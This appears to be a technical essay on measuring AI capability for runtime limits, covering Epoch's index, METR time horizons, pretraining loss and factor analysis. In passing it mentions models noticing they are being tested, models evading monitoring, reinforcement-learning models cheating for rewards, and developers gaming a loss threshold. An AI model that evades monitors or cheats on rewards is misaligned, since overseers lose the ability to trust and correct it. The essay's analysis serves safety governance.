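The equation doesn't fix a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scores 150. One unit in the paper therefore equals about 24 points on the index. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with 160 points is not twice as capable as one with 80.

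Ordinary item response theory uses results on individual questions, whereas Epoch's index uses each benchmark's average score. Question-level results aren't public for many benchmarks, so using averages lets Epoch include far more of them. But splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would double its weight in the index without adding any new information.

Ho and colleagues left out results from scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, to avoid overrating models tuned for one test. This matters for a limiter because the index therefore describes a model under fairly ordinary test conditions and misses much of what an operator can add to it. The index does reflect some differences in computing power. In one set of results from Epoch AI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 points without extended reasoning and 142.5 with an allowance of 32,000 tokens for it,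 using the same weights.

### Predicting a score

OTIS Mock AIME is a benchmark of competition mathematics. A curve with D = 137.5 and α = 0.27 per index point roughly matches Epoch AI's published results for it. On this curve, a model with 140 points should solve about 66% of the problems, because σ(α(C − D)) = σ(0.27 × 2.5) = σ(0.675) ≈ 0.66.

Three models have scores within 0.2 points of 140, but Claude Opus 4 solved 60%, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 71% and Grok-3 mini solved 78%. At 150 points the curve predicts 97%, but GPT-5 solved 87%. A single score therefore predicts these results to within about twelve percentage points, which is useful but not very precise. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the fitted values explained about 81% of the variation on average. Some of the errors come from specialised models, which bears on how many dimensions capability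 has.

### Scores that move after the test

The table gives the four highest scores in Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |

The intervals overlap almost completely, so the order of these four is close to a guess. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points either way is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. Some models have much wider intervals. Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8.

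*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's newsletter, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Epoch's earlier trend line had put the next record in mid-November at about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. GPT-6 Astra was close to the trend, and Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range.

A model's score can also change without any change to the model. In June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By September, they were 162.5 and 161.7. Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks jointly, so new results for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and therefore the scores of every other model tested on it.

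This is probably why one Epoch publication gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points and another gives it 169, although a different reasoning setting could also produce a gap of that size. An operator with a limit of 167 would have allowed the model at 166 and blocked it at 169. The operator could freeze the fit when setting the limit, but the index would then exclude newer benchmarks, which are the most informative about the strongest models.

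### Task length as a unit

An index score of 150 is hard to interpret without knowing the index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a human. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. If METR has no reliable time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

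METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve that it fits to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β is the slope. This is the same equation as before, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulty from timing people instead of from the models' scores, so it can fit each model separately, and adding a new model doesn't change the old estimates.

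With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, which are roughly right for Claude Opus 4.6, β(log h − log t) for a one-hour task is 0.6 × ln 12, or about 1.49, so the predicted success rate is 82%. For a 48-hour task, it is 30%. The 80% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1 hour 11 minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon still fails fairly often at tasks that take a person an hour or two.

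A time horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at about a third, and sometimes succeeds at the rest.

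### Running out of long tasks

METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and none takes longer than 30 hours. As models improve, they fail fewer of these tasks, so the horizon estimate depends more on the shape of the curve and on a handful of results. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR adds that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

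METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, changing one assumption at a time. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. The human times are noisy too. One person's time on a task is typically within a factor of three of the true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise could lower the horizon by roughly 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure how large the effect is.

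A number used as a limit has to rise whenever the danger rises, but the 50% horizon can fall when a model improves. In another of these tests, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon did rise, almost doubling.

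In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its task-length estimates, with an estimate of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and by early September its page had no newer estimate. The top of the interval is about 6.5 times the bottom. A limit of 24 hours would fall well inside it, so nobody could tell from this estimate whether the model exceeded the limit.

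Evaluation is also slow. An evaluation typically takes METR one to two weeks, because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check the runs for cheating. By then, the research agent in the opening example would have had its tools changed several times.

### Whether five points always mean the same

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the same rise in the index can change scores on different benchmarks by very different amounts. Going from 140 to 145 raises the predicted score on OTIS Mock AIME from 66% to 88%. On FrontierMath, a similar curve through Epoch's data goes from about 7% to 13%, and scores on easy school mathematics have almost no room left to rise.

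The index agrees fairly well with the logarithm of the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in log horizon, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about five points on the index. A five-point gain could therefore mean moving from 5-minute to 10-minute tasks, or from 16-hour to 32-hour tasks. It isn't obvious that these are equal gains in capability, and they are surely not equal gains in what an agent could do unsupervised.

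Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis. A good one would behave like the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. On Epoch's index, the spacing between models comes from the choice of σ, the logistic curve. This curve treats a rise in score from 27% to 50% as equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. Epoch also has to assume that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

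Lewis is more worried about how benchmarks are designed. People build them to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about one and a half times as steep, on average, as older ones. Epoch's frontier also sped up in 2024, from 6 points a year to 14. Reasoning models arrived that year, but so did many new tests of the mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning they are good at. METR's suite has a similar break between very short tasks and longer ones, so the two measures might show the same acceleration because they share a flaw. Lewis admits that the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

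Time horizons give implausible results when read as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of about 5 hours and Opus 4.6 has one of about 12, so the gain of about 7 hours between two versions of one product would exceed all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is about 1.3 doublings, which is much more believable. But choosing the logarithmic scale for that reason relies on a judgement about the spacing between capability levels that did not come from the data.

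### What a limiter can do with an ordering

Lewis's argument seems right about distances on the scale, but most of the ordering still holds, and some limits depend only on that ordering. For example, "no more capable than GPT-5.5 Pro" means the same thing however the scale is stretched. The operator still has to allow for measurement error and for models that are strong in one field and weak in another.

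The choice of units can change what a barrier function allows. In the earlier worked example, C was 80, the limit was 100 and α was 0.2, so the filter refused a tool that would have added 10 points. If the operator restates the same scores as time horizons that double every five points and reach 16 hours at the limit, the agent starts at 1 hour, with a margin of 15 hours. One step may use a fifth of that margin, or 3 hours, so the horizon may rise to 4 hours. That is two doublings, or 10 points, so the filter now allows the tool.

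The choice of scale determines how early the filter starts blocking upgrades, which matters whenever the readings are uncertain. An operator would have to work out α for each scale and for the region near the limit, using evidence about how far real upgrades move the agent in that region, because a value that seemed cautious at 130 points might not be cautious at 170.

### Scores and paid work

One way to judge the size of a step is to compare what models on either side of it can do for a customer. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Its score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported results for three newer models in July, and Anthropic's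 announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives figures for the later ones.

| Model | Epoch index | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The two measures put the models in nearly the same order. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 swap places, but they are only a point apart on Epoch's index and their intervals overlap. This agreement is decent evidence that the index tracks something outside the benchmarks, because designing a building or editing a video has little in common with most of the index's tests.

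The sizes of the steps match much less well. From Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, the index rose 6.5 points and the share of projects completed rose about 5 percentage points. From GPT-6 Astra to Claude Fable 5.2, the index rose 5 points and the share rose about 20. Differences between developers may explain part of this, since Anthropic's models tend to do better at this work than their index scores suggest. But Claude Opus 5.5 also completed about 21%, so the completion rate rose substantially among Anthropic's own models within a few months. An operator who set a limit at 175 because the rise from 162 to 169 had changed little would have allowed the amount of paid work an agent can finish to double.

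### The slope as a warning sign

Anthropic uses its own version of the index in safety assessments, mainly to see whether progress is speeding up. Its safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI itself has accelerated, so a faster rise in the index would matter even if no single model looked dangerous. Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

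In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The slope increased by a factor of 1.86 (from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 (from 15.7 to 67.4) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model more than doubled the apparent acceleration because the later line then depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview.

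Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its system card puts it 1.0 point above the old trend, which is within the error, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points is about five months of progress. A single model that far above the line could be the start of a faster trend or a one-off gain from a larger model, and the slope alone isn't enough to determine which.

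Ho and colleagues tested this kind of alarm on simulated data. With a realistic amount of noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. When progress did not accelerate, it gave a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof. Lewis's objection also has more force here than against a simple threshold, because a slope depends on equal spacing, and a change in the benchmarks can change the slope even when the models stay the same.

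A delay of two or three months may be acceptable for planning a company's next model, but it is too long for a runtime limit. The alarm also depends on a steady supply of tests that the best models still fail, and METR's experience with long tasks shows that such tests are becoming hard to make. A developer can calculate pretraining loss from ordinary text without them.

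## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so a better model has a lower loss. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. This is the closest anyone has come to proposing a limit on AI based on a single measurement, although it concerns development, not deployment.

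### Calculating the loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", the token that follows. The average of this value over every token in a text is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity.

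Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, so the loss, their average, is about 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

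The same number measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, if the decoder has the same model. The three tokens in the example take 1, 2 and 0.32 bits. Existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of the theoretical total for a long text, so a model with a lower loss can compress the text into a smaller file.

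### Pachocki's argument

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's seemingly separate techniques for different skills mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. The intuition is that a model can keep improving its predictions only by learning more about whatever produced the text. For example, working out what a computer program does helps the model predict the program's next line.

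Pachocki also holds that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression. If so, a measure based on perplexity could be a shared benchmark for general intelligence, and it would keep working no matter how much of the research AI systems took over.

OpenAI published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out from training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities each model assigned to the correct token was therefore about 37% for GPT-3.5, about 40% for GPT-4 and about 47% for the mathematics model.

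Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a pretraining loss between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability reaches about 50%. This range is extrapolated from recent progress, and the 50% mark has no special significance. Pachocki does not know what the new capabilities will be and adds that developers may not be testing for them today.

Pachocki ties this forecast to safety in the central passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to notice more often that they are being tested. The first common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, would therefore hold until developers reached a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning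 a model writes before it answers. Later limits would follow the same pattern.

Pachocki gave a window for new capabilities but no value for the limit. OpenAI staff who defended the post stressed that it was not a specific proposal.

### Seven times faster since February

In OpenAI's data, pretraining loss abruptly began to fall faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the 13 published models, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the change and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

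The difference matters for a limit because getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take five or six months at the newer rate but about three years at the older one.

The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. The later line also covers less than ten months. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data.

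A bigger puzzle is that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own sped up when the loss trend did. Mowshowitz points out that the loss had earlier barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

Epoch's frontier has risen by about 14 index points a year since September 2024. A fall of 0.01 in OpenAI's loss went with a rise of about six points in that frontier before the break and about one point after it. The comparison is rough because the frontier also includes other companies' models, but it's hard to see how anyone could convert a loss into a level of capability when the ratio changes that much.

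METR researchers suggested an explanation on 5 December, in a note that had less review than METR's usual reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason at length before answering. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the loss, and according to METR, the balance between lower loss and better use of tokens has varied over time among OpenAI's models. It seems plausible that loss measures only one of two things that drive capability. This would weaken the case for using loss alone, because a developer at the limit could keep improving how well its models use output tokens.

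### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code.

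The Japanese news report oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. The index here is Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Scores also differed among Anthropic models with nearly equal losses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, its October 2024 update (informally 3.6) scored 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.

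The estimates by Ho and colleagues show almost the same pattern as Anthropic's index, without using the internal benchmarks that might have favoured this conclusion. On the scale of Epoch's public index, they put the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 4 points above the original, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning about 6 points above that. They put GPT-4.5 about 10 points below o3, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the frontier, which a limit on loss would have missed.

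This is strong evidence against the idea that loss is enough. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's broader claim, because reinforcement learning might mostly draw out abilities a model already acquired in pretraining. Raschka similarly says that pretraining supplies the knowledge and later training gives the model access to it. But an operator who wants to know what a system can do has to count the abilities that later training made usable, even if the model acquired them in pretraining.

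Kaplan's next objection is that developers can move the number through the way they set up training or format the evaluation. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, by Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), shows one reason why a loss is so easy to move, which is that it mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions:

- Model A is right 90% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 99%. Its loss is about 0.47.
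- Model B is right 85% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 85%. Its loss is about 0.42.

Model B has the lower loss although it makes more mistakes, because A's confident mistakes add heavily to its loss. If the limit were 0.45, the more accurate model would pass and the less accurate one would fail. A developer could exploit this by making a good model's probabilities more extreme before the measurement. The model's loss would rise, but it would still rank the same answer first, and the developer could undo the change afterwards. An auditor with access to the model could check for this trick, but there are others, such as the model that never uses the letter Z.

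Averaging loss over tokens causes a separate problem, because it can hide an error on a single token. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a common type of transformer can copy some infinitely long string of bits with complete certainty, it will copy some other strings wrongly with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. They tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a 1 at the end. In a string of 1,000 bits, a model that gave the correct last bit a probability of only 0.1% and was certain of all the others would have a loss of about 0.007. Getting the last bit right would barely lower that loss, but a rare, hard token may be the one that matters, such as one in the line of code that makes a program work.

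Kaplan also warns that a cap on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be a more dangerous way to make progress. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, which it may sometimes get by cheating. If so, the limit could make AI less safe even if every developer obeyed it.

### What Anthropic would measure

Kaplan wants developers to track several quantities instead of one: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data on these with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers related measures of the share of AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power.

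These are closer to the dangers that a limit is meant to prevent, since a model that can evade monitoring is a problem at any loss. But they are harder to turn into a rule, because developers would have to agree on how to measure each one and on what happens when only one crosses its threshold. Loss, by contrast, is simple to calculate, which is part of its appeal to people who want an agreement soon.

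### Tokens of different sizes

Even the simple calculation depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives the first a probability of 25% and the second a probability of 100%. Both models predict the word equally well, but the second model's average loss per token is 0.69. Under a naive common limit, Anthropic would appear much closer to the limit than OpenAI for reasons unrelated to capability.

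Several OpenAI researchers quickly replied that it is not hard to adjust for this. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes most of the difference. Davidmanheim answered that a fair proposal should have included the adjustment from the start.

Agreeing on which text to measure loss on would be harder. Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves come from different data, and each company used its own code to measure them, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling more steadily before. To compare levels, the companies would need a shared test set that none of them had trained on. A set made only of code, like OpenAI's, might miss much of what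 a model had learned about biology.

### The case for tracking it anyway

Many people who accept these objections still want developers to publish their losses. Mowshowitz thinks the measure misses at least half the picture but calls it highly useful. He argues that, at first, the trend within one company's model family matters more than comparisons between companies. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped analyze OpenAI's data, described perplexity as a natural metric for setting limits in many possible agreements.

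The main alternative people discuss is a cap on computing power. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, considers loss much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. A developer with better algorithms could train a stronger model without exceeding a compute cap. A limit on loss would account for that improvement, at least in pretraining.

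Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, disagrees, arguing that a limit on finished models would let algorithmic progress accumulate while it was in place, so capability could jump when the limit lifted or when someone stole the research. Stein-Perlman also thinks developers could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to game than most other plausible metrics, except through deliberate sabotage, but agrees that any limit that covers only pretraining is fundamentally insufficient.

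Pretraining loss is probably most useful as an early warning, and it can serve that purpose even if it doesn't convert neatly into capability. It showed a change in 2026 that the capability indices did not, and a developer can measure it before the later stages of training begin.

### A gate before deployment

During pretraining, loss has many of the properties required of a barrier function. The developer can read it directly while the model trains, and it usually changes gradually. It stops changing when the developer stops the run, so the system is passively safe, like the robot that stays where it is when it receives no command. If the limit were 0.70 and a model had reached 0.72, the developer could check the loss more often and stop the run before the loss fell below 0.70.

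Once pretraining ends, there is no further change in loss to control. The loss depends only on the weights, so for the research agent in the opening example it is the same on Thursday as on Monday. Longer reasoning doesn't change it either, since Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. A limit on loss could have prevented the model's release to the operator, but the loss does not reflect anything the operator or the agent does afterwards.

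The operator could calculate a new loss from the text the agent reads during deployment. That number would change constantly, but mostly because some texts are easier to predict than others. For example, if the agent opened the same file twice, the loss would fall because the second copy is easy to predict from the first, even though the agent would be no more capable.

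## How much one number captures and what a limit on it lets through

Suppose an operator worries that an agent could become dangerously good at hacking or biology, but has only one general capability score. The score is enough if skill at hacking and biology rises and falls with it. If not, one of those skills could rise while the score barely changes, or the operator could refuse harmless upgrades to be safe. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers now apply the methods that grew out of this work to language models.

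### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations between many test scores by a few hidden quantities, called factors. With a single factor, the equation for one benchmark is

z = λf + e

Here z is an AI model's score on the benchmark, rescaled so that the average across models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The general factor f is on the same scale. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on f, and the residual e is everything specific to that benchmark. The factor explains λ² of the variance in scores, so a loading of 0.9 means it explains 81%.

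If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on the general factor and share nothing else, their correlation should be 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If the actual correlation were 0.9, they would have something else in common, such as a need for programming, and that would be a reason to add another factor.

Principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across models. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one, so the percentages of variance from the two methods aren't quite comparable.

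### The evidence for a single dimension

Benchmarks of different skills rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore predicts its rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

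Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Part of this gap may come from the tests. Models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds of questions and give very reliable scores. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range than a full set of human tests, with nothing on spatial ability.

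*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed study of recent models. Zhu took scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and had usable data for 421 configurations, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately. The main results rest on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. In a three-factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share.

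Zhu also tested how well a single number predicts a score that wasn't used to calculate it. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each configuration's score on it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where always guessing a benchmark's average score gives an error of about 1.

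Those figures come from ridge regression, a linear method. With two decision-tree methods, using the three factors instead of the single average increased the error by 0.18 and 0.23. The linear result deserves more weight, because the tree methods predicted less well to begin with and 96 configurations may be too few for them. Even so, the extra factors add only a little to what a single average can predict.

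In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), one factor explained 75% of the total variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. The scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's, so the agreement between the two analyses is weaker confirmation than it would be if the scores came from separate sources.

### One factor, three or eight

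Other researchers have found more dimensions. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning.

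| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Main rule for the number of factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Hull method |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | Parallel analysis, then a better-fitting model |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | Parallel analysis |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

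Some of the disagreement comes from the rule used to decide how many factors to keep. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than the corresponding factor from a table of random numbers of the same size. In Zhu's data, the largest factor explained as much variance as 9.53 average benchmarks, compared with 1.79 for random data. The second explained 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data, so parallel analysis kept one factor. The Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against complexity, would have kept four factors from the same scores.

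Kaiser's rule keeps any factor that explains more variance than one average test. With 44 tests, that threshold is only about 2.3% of the total variance, so the rule can keep factors that are real but small. The Hull method selects the number of factors that best balances fit and simplicity. Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the only correct number. Ilić and Gignac got one factor from parallel analysis, but a single factor fitted their data poorly, so their final model adds a narrower factor for knowledge and reading.

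The result also depends on which models are studied. Burnell and colleagues used models from 2020 to early 2023. Developers had trained some of them to follow instructions, while others could only continue a text. Instruction-tuned models tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). A set made up only of instruction-tuned models would not show that contrast. The exact number of factors is also uncertain, because the study covered only 29 models and the statistical fit was poor.

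The language-modelling factor in that study mostly reflects how well a model predicts text, which is also what pretraining loss measures. The correlation between this factor and the reasoning factor was only 0.22, with an interval that included zero. This fits Kaplan's objection that a limit on loss can miss large gains in reasoning.

A wide range of release dates makes abilities look more closely linked than they are among models of the same age. Suppose a model's coding skill and biology skill are each the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the model's release date, is the same for both skills and has a variance of 4. The other part is specific to the skill and has a variance of 1. The correlation between the two skills is then 4/5, or 0.8, across all models, but 0 among models released on the same day.

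Real models are not that extreme, but release date explains about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu removed the release-date trend from the scores on every benchmark, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points is −5.3 to 32.7, so the data are also consistent with no drop. Removing the trend also removes real progress, since newer models are mostly better. The adjusted figure is more relevant to an operator choosing among current models.

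Model size can have the same effect. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such studies is often a stand-in for the number of parameters. According to Zhu's summary of that work, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance on another leaderboard, and adjusting the scores for model size reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities, along with measurement error, produce the scores. This model removes the dominant factor and predicts scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than models based on scaling laws.

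The general factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at four benchmarks over time. One component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer calls these results provisional. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has a dominant factor, so specialisation has not made a general score useless.

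### Comparing models and changing one

All of these correlations compare different models, whereas a runtime limiter has to deal with changes to a single system. Among schoolchildren, height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Similarly, a code interpreter could make an agent much better at programming without making it better at biology, even if the two skills are closely correlated across models.

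Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer can only improve everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and a developer has to work on each one, but customers want all of them, so the scores still rise together. The scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

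The "Claudiness" in the title is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. The largest component in Epoch AI's data explained about half the variance. The second, "Claudiness", separated models good at agentic tasks from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this second component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 was among the lowest. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and the benefits apparently did not carry over fully to mathematics. But the second component was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI does not consider it strong evidence.

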